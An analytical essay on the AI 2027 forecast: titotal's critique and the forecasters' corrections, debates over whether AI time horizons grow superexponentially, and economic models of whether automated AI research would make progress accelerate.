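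The forecasters also argue that such tests shouldn't count for too much, because METR's series is noisy and joins three sets of tasks with different properties. That caution is reasonable whether the fit is good or bad, and they apply it to their own side by not treating the improved fit as real evidence for superexponential growth. Still, this was titotal's most productive objection, because a simple test the forecasters had skipped exposed a nine-month error in the forecast.

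Part of the exponential curve's poor fit comes from the forecasters' short doubling time of 4.5 months, not from the bug. Titotal thought they should have estimated the long-term trend instead of the current pace, which might be temporary. By December 2025 the forecasters had raised their median estimate of the doubling time to between 5.5 and 6 months.

### The graph that the public saw

The AI 2027 website showed a graph of past time horizons with a curve rising steeply through 2027. Alexander shared a version of it as AI 2027's prediction. Kokotajlo posted that new data seemed consistent with the prediction, but that it was far too early to tell.

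Titotal noticed that neither timelines model had produced this curve. According to the caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the models used 10%. The graph also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, the two earliest AI models in METR's data. The forecasters said horizons that short were not meaningful, but they kept GPT-3.5, which had a horizon of 8 seconds compared with 2 for GPT-3. Lifland confirmed that the curve was only meant to give a rough sense of the model. After plotting it against simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, he agreed that it didn't represent them.

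The forecasters later found that they had drawn a different curve from the one they intended. They had made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the time horizon 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon itself. The resulting curve was at the edge of the model's range in 2025 and ended up in a similar place by early 2027. Lifland had planned to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time before publication. The website now shows the old curve alongside actual runs.

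The AI 2027 team apologised for the bug but thought titotal overestimated its importance. The public curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so new AIs that landed on the curve were ahead of what the model typically predicted. The team argued that, with the right curve, the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates.

That gets the direction right, but it doesn't support the public claim. A few results above a model's central path suggest that the current doubling time is shorter than the model assumed. As the forecasters concede, such results give little evidence about whether doubling times will keep shrinking, which was the controversial part. The public curve also differed from the model's, so new data points landing on it didn't show that the model was doing well.

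### Six stories that fit the data

METR's graph had 11 data points when titotal wrote. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and the curves fit almost equally well. One was AI 2027's type of curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, and its horizon reached infinity before 2030. The other, which titotal called "quadexp", reached a horizon of only a few months by then.

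Titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust, and endorsed none of them:

| Story | Reaches 1.5 months (Jurkovic's requirement) | Reaches 10 years (Lifland's requirement) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with research speed-up | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast pace of 2024–2025 is the new normal | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
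| Quadexp | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off at a horizon of 10 hours | never | never |

The forecasters fully accepted this point and said the section would have fit well on their own blog. They had already called their choice of curve fairly arbitrary, though they found quadexp less plausible. AI 2027 cannot be read as a straightforward extrapolation of data, because the data do not determine which of these curves is right.

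This criticism is less damaging to the forecast as a probability distribution. The simulation did include exponential growth with a wide range of doubling times, so it covers both exponential stories, though always with a research speed-up added. It does not cover a lasting plateau or a curve that accelerates without reaching infinity. Titotal also notes that most of the six stories lead to a superhuman coder within ten years, because they share the assumptions that current trends will continue, that such an AI is possible, and that METR's time horizons are a reasonable measure of progress.

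Because the data provide so little evidence, the weight given to superexponential growth has to rest on arguments about why extending AI to longer tasks might get easier. The forecasters agree, and by December they thought those arguments justified a weight above the original 45%. On this question, the criticism led them to raise the weight, when titotal had wanted it lowered.

### The second model

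Some defenders of the forecast pointed out that Lifland preferred the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which depends much less on superexponential growth. Titotal thought that model was in many ways worse. One problem was the S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, which the forecasters had guessed would level off at around 2.0. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the curve had already almost reached it. Lifland replied that a much lower ceiling makes no sense, because reference solutions score 1.0 and higher scores seem possible. He is right, but the upper part of the curve is then based on judgment.

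More seriously, titotal found that the simulation never used the fitted curve. The curve implied saturation between early 2026 and early 2027. The code instead used ranges that the forecasters had chosen, from September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland and from August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic. Titotal at first wrote that the forecasters had left these ranges out of the write-up, then found them in a table and retracted the claim.

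The forecasters defended their right to adjust a statistical fit, and clarified the text. But they basically agreed that the RE-Bench stage served no purpose, blamed time pressure, and dropped it from their next model. They also conceded that shortening the doubling time after this stage made little sense in runs where growth was supposed to be exponential. The benchmark had made the second model look better grounded in data than the first, but it affected the result almost entirely through the forecasters' intuitions.

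### What the forecasters conceded

AI Futures Project had offered bounties for criticism and paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. Besides the corrections above, Lifland removed an argument for superexponential growth that in fact weighed against it. The write-up had cited the shrinking delay between finishing a model and releasing it. But if companies used to hold models back longer, faster releases account for part of the apparent speed-up, and the underlying progress was slower than it looks.

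According to the December reply, all the fixes together moved the median in Lifland's time-horizon forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The median wait from publication in April 2025 rose from 28 months to 55. Most of the increase came from the May update, which followed Johnson's feedback and added the missing diminishing returns to research. Fixing the interpolation bug added the other nine months.

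In their first reply, the forecasters Lifland and Kokotajlo wrote that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility and that titotal's points did not significantly move their median. Lifland later added a note, however, that a significant move was plausible. In December they still considered 2027 plausible, and they rejected the word "bad". They argued that large corrections are normal in a young field, citing an older model by Tom Davidson in which fixing some key inputs had moved the median from about 2040 to about 2030.

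A 30% chance is enough to call 2027 plausible. The fixes removed mistakes in the calculation, but the corrected model still relies on the same guesses about the required horizon, the shape of the curve and the final multiplier, which are its weakest inputs.

### Is a rough model better than none?

Titotal accepts toy models as an intellectual exercise, but objects that AI 2027 attached one to a gripping story and presented it as rigorous research, and that people then based life decisions on it. In physics, a model needs a strong conceptual justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, and titotal thinks this one has neither. Titotal offers no rival forecast, on the grounds that a precise date would only make people overconfident. Titotal instead recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty, and warns against actions that would backfire badly if the forecast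 is wrong.

Lifland replied that everyone has to rely on some forecast. Law school, for example, costs a lot now and pays off over a whole career, so it looks like a worse choice if AI will soon transform the job. Ignoring the question amounts to assuming that such AI is far away. Lifland thinks combining intuition with a model is better than using intuition alone. The forecasters compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which help armies prepare even though no one expects the games to predict the war.

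They also see benefits in publishing even if the model is wrong. Readers can see where the dates come from, other researchers can build on the work or correct it, and people can check predictions about the next year or two before the final one can be tested. Lifland agrees with planning for extreme uncertainty but finds the advice too vague to follow by itself. It could mean spreading the probability evenly over the next thousand years or giving some weight to the short timelines common inside AI companies, which would lead to very different plans.

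Both sides want plans that hold up if the forecast is wrong, so they disagree less than their tone suggests. Lifland's argument shows that making an estimate is better than making none, but not that this model is better than an informed guess. That depends on whether the model's structure adds information or only converts the forecasters' intuitions into a date. In the superexponential runs, the forecast changes little when the starting horizon changes, which suggests that the date mostly reflects those intuitions.

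Johnson did not object to publishing such models, but wanted them to present first the assumptions that most affect the result, along with tests showing how the result changes with the inputs. This middle position seems right. The forecasters did some of this in the May update. Critics found the bugs only because the code was public, which is a point in favour of publishing, but the corrections came after almost a million people had visited the website. The forecasters estimated that the timelines model had received about 5% as much effort as the story, and almost none of the story's reviewers had looked at it. In December 2025, eight months after publication, Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up gained a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

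## Does each doubling of task length get easier?

In the AI 2027 forecast, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the time horizon would grow superexponentially. He told AXRP that by 2026 his figure was about 90%. He thinks horizons would accelerate even if AI did nothing to speed up research. He measures research progress by effective compute and counts every tenfold increase as the same amount of progress. If doublings get easier, each one needs a smaller proportional increase in effective compute than the one before.

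Assuming that each doubling gets easier moves forecasts by years. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that when Kokotajlo put an exponential curve into the team's newer model and left the other inputs alone, the predicted arrival of an AI able to replace a company's whole coding staff moved from 2029 to 2034. Past measurements can't show which curve is right, as *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also finds, so the forecasters rely on arguments about what long tasks require.

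### Skills that carry over

Lifland divides the skills an AI needs into specialised knowledge and what he calls long-horizon agency: making plans, breaking a problem into parts, noticing mistakes and dropping an approach that isn't working. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more knowledge, which an AI has to pick up piece by piece, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes better planning and error correction. An AI uses those skills many times in nearly every long task, so a single improvement helps with nearly all of them.

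By this reasoning, going from one month to two should take less progress than going from one hour to two. In AI 2027, each doubling takes 10% less progress than the one before, so the one-month doubling takes about 46% as much as the one-hour doubling. Lifland told AXRP that, for the newer model, he guessed how hard various jumps would be without checking what curve his guesses implied, then chose a curve that roughly matched them. In his guesses, the acceleration became substantial only at horizons of weeks to months, later than in the curve he used.

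Titotal doubts that long tasks are so similar to shorter ones. An amateur can often finish a one-week programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a one-year job takes someone with years of experience. Language models also learn from examples, and there are many more examples of short tasks than of long ones. An AI could therefore do well at every length anyone has tested and still lack something that longer projects need.

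Some evidence suggests that skills carry over less well from short tasks to long ones in AIs than in people. Employers use one-week trials to fill jobs that last for years, and this works fairly well for people. *Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* points out that AIs can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs. The post still finds acceleration plausible, because an AI that could do weeks of real work might need only slight changes to do years of it. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, so an AI's measured horizon might be several months by the time it can do weeks of real work.

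In *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, Hilton doubts that any skill lets people do projects of arbitrary length. Hilton thinks a project of ten million person-years could be much harder than ten projects of one million, because someone has to fit the ten intricate parts together. Hilton also says that chess programs didn't need less new skill to go from a rating of 3400 to 3500 than from 2400 to 2500, although a similar argument would have predicted that gains would get easier as programs mastered tactics.

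Lifland replied that the comparison uses the wrong part of the rating scale. The best human players are rated around 2800, so a program at 3400 is far beyond them and may be near the limit of how well anyone can play. He argued that an AI that can do million-year tasks is only about as good as the best people. Increasing its task length from one million years to ten million would be like raising a rating from 2799.99 to 2799.991, while going from one hour to ten would be more like gaining 100 points. He acknowledged that he was mostly restating his intuition.

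His reply assumes that an AI's horizon rises sharply as the AI approaches the level of the best people. That is also the conclusion of a separate argument, about infinite horizons, so the two arguments are less independent than they seem.

Hilton also gives a reason to expect exponential growth. When a task is twice as long, an AI in training gets feedback half as often for the same amount of compute, so doubling the horizon should take about twice the compute. If compute grows exponentially, so does the horizon. This argument assumes that tasks that are long for AI are also long for people, an assumption Hilton calls speculative. Hilton does expect growth to accelerate eventually, because AI will speed up research.

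Mathematics may be a counterexample. The AI researcher Noam Brown observed that the time people need for the math problems AI could solve grew about tenfold each year, from five seconds for grade-school problems to one minute, ten minutes, and then about 100 minutes for the International Mathematical Olympiad. At that pace, Brown expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar reward, perhaps in 2028, but it did so in 2026. Hilton wrote that a careful study confirming this acceleration would be substantial evidence against the feedback argument. But solving one famous problem doesn't show a 50% success rate on problems of that length. Researchers rarely announce the problems AI fails to solve, and those it solves may be unusually well suited to AI.

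### Could the horizon become infinite?

METR made a shorter argument in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. If an AI could do every task that human experts can, with a success rate of at least 80%, its 80% horizon would be infinite, because its success rate would not fall below 80% at any task length. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the horizon must have grown faster than exponentially at some point.

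METR's success formula, log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂(t), shows what would have to change. It puts the 50% horizon at

t = 2^(α/β).

Here α reflects how reliable the AI is on one-minute tasks, and β how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. If α rises steadily while β stays the same, the horizon grows exponentially. A falling β has a much larger effect, because halving β squares the horizon in minutes. When Hilton ran METR's code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out at α = 4.13 and β = 0.70. Keeping that α and lowering β gives:

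| β | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 hour |
| 0.35 | 59 hours |
| 0.175 | 106 years of working time |
| 0 | infinite |

The infinite-horizon argument therefore implies that β will fall to zero, or even that success will start to rise with length. Lifland told AXRP that he expects the success curve to flatten gradually, but said this may not be happening yet.

An AI can be better than people and still have a β above zero. METR's human testers also failed more often on longer tasks (Hilton's figures for them are α = 2.55 and β = 0.39), which is why their horizon was only about 90 minutes. An AI that matched the testers at every length would have the same horizon, and a slightly better one would still have a finite horizon. The AI 2027 write-up noted this problem and put little weight on the argument.

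Lifland has since chosen a definition that avoids it. He defines a task's length as the time a person typical for the job would need, assuming they eventually finish. An AI succeeds if it does the task at least as fast, with no more than its fair share of computing power. A much better AI then has a lot of time to spare on long tasks. If it can fit in 100 independent attempts, each with a 2% chance of working, and can tell when one has worked, it succeeds 1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87% of the time.

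*Are AI time horizons inherently superexponential* objects that the argument begs the question. If AI can't become superhuman without superexponential growth, then either growth will be superexponential or AI is not on course to become superhuman, and the post finds the second more likely. This is a good objection to anyone who uses the argument to show that superhuman AI is coming, but it has less force against Lifland, who already expects such AI for other reasons.

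The argument doesn't show when growth would become faster than exponential. Even if the horizon does become infinite one day, growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before then. Lifland thinks such a sudden change is unlikely, but that is again a judgment about how skills develop. METR calls the argument good, but notes that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be.

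### Kokotajlo's crossing lines

Kokotajlo has a toy model in which an infinite horizon follows from quite ordinary progress. A physicist restated it in the comments on AI Futures Project's blog. People and AI both achieve more when they work for longer, and the model draws each as a straight line:

people: h₀ + h·t
AI: a₀ + a·t

The AI starts ahead (a₀ is larger than h₀) because it knows a lot and works fast. People gain more from each extra hour (h is larger than a), so they eventually catch up. The horizon is the working time at which the lines cross:

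t = (a₀ − h₀)/(h − a).

As the AI's slope a approaches the human slope h, the bottom of the fraction goes to zero and the crossing point runs off to infinity. Suppose people start at 0 points and gain 10 an hour, and the AI starts at 20. The table shows two ways its slope might improve from 5 points an hour:

| Year | AI's slope, rising by 1 each year | Horizon | AI's slope, closing half the gap each year | Horizon |
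|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 hours | 5 | 4 hours |
| 1 | 6 | 5 hours | 7.5 | 8 hours |
| 2 | 7 | 6.7 hours | 8.75 | 16 hours |
| 3 | 8 | 10 hours | 9.38 | 32 hours |
| 4 | 9 | 20 hours | 9.69 | 64 hours |
| 5 | 10 | infinite | 9.84 | 128 hours |

When the AI's slope rises by a steady point a year, the horizon grows by 25%, then 33%, 50% and 100%, and then becomes infinite. In the fifth year, the AI goes from gaining 9 points an hour to gaining 10, the same increase as in earlier years. The infinite horizon only means that people no longer catch up with the AI.

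But when the AI closes half of the remaining gap each year, the same model gives exponential growth, because the AI's slope approaches the human slope but never reaches it. The model gives superexponential growth only if AI matches people, by some finite date, in how much it gains from extra time. Kokotajlo expects that it will, but someone who doubts this can accept the rest of the model and still forecast exponential growth.

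The physicist mainly objects that performance doesn't rise in a straight line. In the studies they had in mind, an AI's chance of success grows roughly with the logarithm of the computing power it uses on a problem, and at some point more computing power stops helping. People would level off too, and even Einstein would eventually have stopped making progress if given 100 years.

If both curves flatten, the AI's horizon could still become infinite, because its curve could end up above the human one at every length. But the horizon can stay finite if the AI levels off first. Suppose the AI in the example can never score more than 100 points. People then pass it after ten hours at the latest, however quickly it reached 100. Making the AI faster would not extend its horizon past that point, so forecasters would have to predict when the ceiling will rise.

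### Finite systems and accumulating errors

The physicist also argues that no finite system can have an infinite horizon. Any machine that moves one-kilogram blocks one metre each will eventually run out of energy if there are enough blocks. Similarly, computers play chess far better than people but can't solve infinitely long chess puzzles.

*AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* distinguishes tasks that take long because they are hard from those that take long because they have many steps. A smarter AI can do harder tasks, but every step still carries some risk of an error that the AI can't undo. If an AI makes one such error per 100 hours of work on average, its chance of finishing a task of t hours is e^(−t/100), and its 50% horizon is 69 hours. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so halving it at regular intervals gives exponential growth. The horizon would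 be infinite only if the error rate were zero.

The same point came up in the discussion under Hilton's post. An AI that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks should succeed at only about 90% of tasks made up of ten of these in a row, and its 50% horizon would be about 69 million years. Lifland called this the main argument pushing him toward a finite horizon, though he still found it strange that an AI at the limits of intelligence would almost always fail at long enough tasks.

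The objection is probably right that the horizon will never be infinite, but this barely changes the forecasts. AI 2027 used its curve only up to the horizon of a superhuman coder. A curve that accelerates until the horizon reaches a million years and then levels off gives practically the same date as one that goes to infinity. Errors would change the date if they were already the main limit on AI. It is difficult to tell whether they are, because METR's longer tasks have more steps and are also harder. As *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* concludes, growth should stay exponential if random errors are the bottleneck, and should accelerate for a while if ability is.

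### What a 1,000-year horizon means

Part of the dispute is about how to describe a 1,000-year task, rather than about what an AI that could do it would be capable of. Titotal first read it as a task that would take an immortal computer science graduate 1,000 years, and concluded that an AI able to do it would be a superintelligence. Readers replied that some existing software took 1,000 person-years to write. Titotal then called such an AI "extremely powerful" instead.

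The physicist's point about working lifetimes has a similar source. A software engineer might work for 40 years and spend a quarter of that time, or ten years, on actual engineering. An AI that reliably did ten-year tasks would already be beyond any individual, so it could be superhuman with a finite horizon. The physicist thinks that even one month at 80% reliability might be enough for a superhuman coder.

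METR's tasks offer little guidance here because they are self-contained, while most projects that last months involve other people. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job alone. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its tasks involve going back and forth with a person.

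If forecasters define the horizon by comparing AI with people, as Kokotajlo's toy model does, it becomes infinite when AI outperforms people at every task length, and growth has to be superexponential before then. If they define it as the task length at which AI reaches a fixed success rate, it may stay finite and grow exponentially forever. Some finite horizon will still be enough for a superhuman coder, but nobody knows which.

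Changing the definition therefore moves the uncertainty from the shape of the curve to the required horizon, so anyone who changes either the curve or the requirement should reconsider the other. In the AI 2027 model, before any research speed-up, exponential growth reached Jurkovic's requirement of 1.5 months only eight months later than superexponential growth reached Lifland's requirement of ten years. Kokotajlo attached a warning to his 2034 date because, with an exponential curve, he would interpret horizons differently and might want a different requirement. The five-year delay may thus overstate how much the choice of curve matters.

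### Measuring performance against working time

Whether AI is catching up with people at handling longer tasks is an empirical question, and METR's success curves provide a rough test. With Hilton's figures, the curves for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the human testers cross at about 34 minutes. The AI does better than the testers on shorter tasks and worse on longer ones, much as in Kokotajlo's model.

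Later models may have nearly caught up. In the discussion of *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant compares the slopes again and finds that a Claude 4.5 model's slope almost matches that of the human testers. The two curves are so nearly parallel that they cross only at 444 billion minutes, or 3.7 million years of working time. That number is not meaningful in itself, because a small change in the slopes moves it a long way. With the α values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the testers, the curves cross at about 780 billion minutes if their slopes differ by 0.04, and at about 3 billion if they differ by 0.05.

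The near match in slopes would still be important if it held up, but the same participant notes that this Claude is somewhat less reliable on short tasks than the GPT-5 models. Doing worse on short tasks flattens an AI's curve without showing any skill at long projects. The human testers are also a weak standard, since their own success fell quickly as tasks got longer.

Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, found that the 50% and 80% horizons in METR's data grow at the same rate. This counts against a general flattening of the curves, which would have moved the two horizons apart. Under METR's formula, the 50% horizon is 2^(1.39/β) times the 80% horizon, and a flatter curve has a smaller β. The ratio is about 4 when β is 0.70 and 16 when β is 0.35.

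A better test would give people and AIs the same tasks and score both after one hour, two hours, four hours and so on. METR's measurements don't do this, because they give each AI a fixed budget per task and record whether it succeeds. Kokotajlo wants to know how steeply AI performance rises with working time, whether this slope is steeper for newer models, and how far they still are from people. AI Futures Project quotes him as saying that the answer could change his view a lot in either direction. If each new model narrowed the gap in slope between AIs and people by a similar amount, he would have good evidence that horizons will accelerate. If each instead closed a similar fraction of what remained, exponential growth would be the better forecast. If AI scores levelled off after a few hours while people kept improving, even exponential growth might be too fast a forecast.

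## When does automated research make progress accelerate?

Time horizons can also accelerate if AI speeds up research and the speedup outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Economists have a standard equation for weighing these two effects, and most forecasts of an AI-driven acceleration use some version of it.

### The idea-production equation

The economist Charles Jones published the basic model in 1995. Applied to AI software, it reads

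(dA/dt)/A = k·R^λ·A^(−β).

A is software efficiency, the useful work done per unit of computing power, so the left side is the relative growth rate of efficiency. R is research effort and k is a constant.

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. Researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. With λ = 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, every doubling of A divides the growth rate by about 1.4 unless effort rises. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicate text from training data and balancing model size against the amount of data.

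Suppose that people do the research and that R grows at a constant relative rate g. More effort raises the growth rate of A, and harder ideas lower it. The two effects cancel when λ·g equals β times the growth rate of A, so A settles at

growth rate of A = (λ/β)·g.

If A grows faster than this for a while, ideas get harder to find more quickly than effort rises, and growth slows again. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, λ/β is 1.2, so if research effort doubles every year, efficiency doubles 1.2 times a year.

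Steady exponential progress in software may therefore reflect exponential growth in staff and computing power, so it doesn't show that progress can sustain itself. If effort stopped growing in this example, each doubling of efficiency would take 41% longer than the one before.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed amount of computing power. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. The equation becomes

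(dA/dt)/A = k′·A^(λ−β),

where k′ is another constant. Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. A doubling of research effort then produces more than one doubling of efficiency, which more than doubles the effort again. At exactly r = 1 growth stays exponential, and below 1 it slows down.

The doubling ratio is 2^(β−λ). Here are three examples with λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of 12 months:

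| β | r | Doubling ratio | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 9.1 months | 6.4 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.11 | 18.2 months | 30.6 months |

Progress can accelerate gradually even when r is above 1. With r = 1.2 in the top row, the tenth doubling still takes more than half as long as the first, and the model takes 15 years to reach infinity. The speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, which r alone doesn't determine. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, r is also 1.2, but each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

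### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The simplest way to include it is the Cobb-Douglas form, which multiplies the two inputs:

R = L^a·E^(1−a),

where L is labor, E is experiment compute and a is the weight on labor. If labor and compute matter equally, a is ½. With E fixed, doubling labor then multiplies research effort by only √2, which halves the effective r. An r of 1.2 becomes 0.6, the doubling ratio in the top row of the table rises from 0.93 to 1.15, and the acceleration dies out. To keep it going with equal weights, r would have to be above 2.

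A large burst of progress could still come first. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate what one leading company could do with its present computing power. If AI reached expert level at today's running costs, the company could run enough AI researchers to do the work of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

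In the Cobb-Douglas example, a thousandfold increase in labor would multiply research effort by about 32 and make progress about eight times as fast. If efficiency had been doubling every 12 months, the doubling time would fall to 1.5 months. Each later doubling would take 15% longer than the one before, but the first five would take about ten months altogether. Progress would slow to its old pace after 15 doublings. These figures assume that the formula holds for such a large increase in labor, which nobody has tested.

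Under Cobb-Douglas, enough labor can make up for any shortage of compute. Economists describe stricter and looser bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Cobb-Douglas is the case σ = 1. With equal weights and fixed compute, extra labor multiplies research effort by these factors:

| Increase in labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | σ = 2 |
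|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

When σ is 0.5, no amount of labor can more than double research effort. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that whenever σ is below 1, growth on fixed compute can explode only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI. If σ is above 1, compute eventually stops mattering, and an r above 1 is enough for an explosion.

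### Can labor replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure σ, using yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more compute per employee, as expected if labor and compute are easy to swap. Their estimate of σ was 2.58.

But AI models also grew enormously, so an experiment close to the size of the best models needed more and more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore estimated a second version that counts how many such experiments a company can run, and got a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra labor useless without more experiments.

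The same 27 observations thus support either no bottleneck or an almost total one. The higher estimate also fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe that result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1 and would rule out an explosion.

The data on experiment compute are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

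Whether automated research makes progress accelerate depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and that more research could improve these methods. But small runs may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. In the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model, extrapolation removes the bottleneck only if AI keeps getting better at it.

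### Estimates of r

When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated r this way in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. They concluded that software had probably improved faster than effort had grown. Davidson and Thomas Houlden then modelled how fast and how large a software intelligence explosion might be, using estimates from computer vision.

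At Epoch AI, Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated r for computer chess in 2024, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did so for language models and computer vision in 2025. Tadepalli compares these estimates with a new one:

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
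| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend below it. The evidence therefore leans toward acceleration if labor is the only bottleneck. If experiments account for even a third of research effort and their compute is fixed, the effective r falls below 1 for every central estimate except the one for language models.

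Chan and colleagues calculate that with r at Ho and Whitfill's central values and no other bottlenecks, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The idea-production equation shows how sensitive this is. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes

0.9/((λ − β)·g₀) years,

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. If efficiency starts out tripling every year and λ is 1, that comes to 1.7 years with r = 1.9 but 4.9 years with r = 1.2. It takes even longer if λ is lower. Getting there in 1.5 years therefore requires a high r or a jump in the pace as soon as AI takes over.

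Estimates of r differ so much partly because researchers disagree about how fast AI software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency, from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold when all improvements are included. They assume that research effort, including compute, tripled each year, and combine this with a threefold gain in efficiency to get an r of about 1. With the same growth in effort, a 1.5-fold gain would imply an r of 0.37, and a tenfold gain an r of 2.1.

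Most estimates also use the efficiency of training. Tadepalli argues that the cost of running AI matters more, because it determines how many AI researchers a company can have. The best available measure is the computing power needed to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test, which has fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year. Staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so this measure alone would give an r of 1.36. Because it comes from a small number of models over a short period, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, which lowered r to 1.07.

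Counting only staff can make r look too high. Experiment compute was growing too, so some of the progress attributed to extra researchers may have come from extra experiments. Automated researchers working with fixed compute wouldn't have those extra experiments. The method also requires steady growth, which may have ended. Cunningham and colleagues point to OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

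### When AI can do only some of the research

The equation for fully automated research assumes that AI can replace researchers at every task. In Tadepalli's model, AI does a growing share of research tasks while a fixed number of people do the rest. The tasks complement each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the remaining human work limits research output. When AI can do half the tasks, unlimited AI labor could raise output about sixfold at most. When it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370-fold.

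An explosion then requires two kinds of progress. AI has to take over the remaining tasks fast enough to keep raising this limit, and the software has to become efficient enough to supply the labor for them. People become the bottleneck if AI stops taking over tasks, while if the software stops becoming more efficient, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labor over more and more tasks. Each kind of progress has its own version of r, and both must be above 1.

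Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizons. If research tasks vary in length as METR's longer tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli counts only about 46% of past horizon growth, because the rest came from additional training compute. The results are 3.45 for the spread of automation (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency.

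Both figures were above 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all other inputs combined. The model leaves out shortages of experiment compute, which would lower the 49%. It also treats task length as the only obstacle to automating research, but people may still be needed for short tasks that require good judgment.

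Cunningham and colleagues ask how much each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research effort for the acceleration to sustain itself, which avoids having to specify how AI and people divide the work. In their data, a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With r at about 1, that doubling must also double research effort, which requires a gain of roughly 15% per point. They estimate the actual gain at about 9%, even taking at face value a staff survey that probably overstates it. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort by only about 50%. But they think the gain per point has been rising, so the feedback could later become strong enough to sustain the acceleration.

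### Limits on working in parallel
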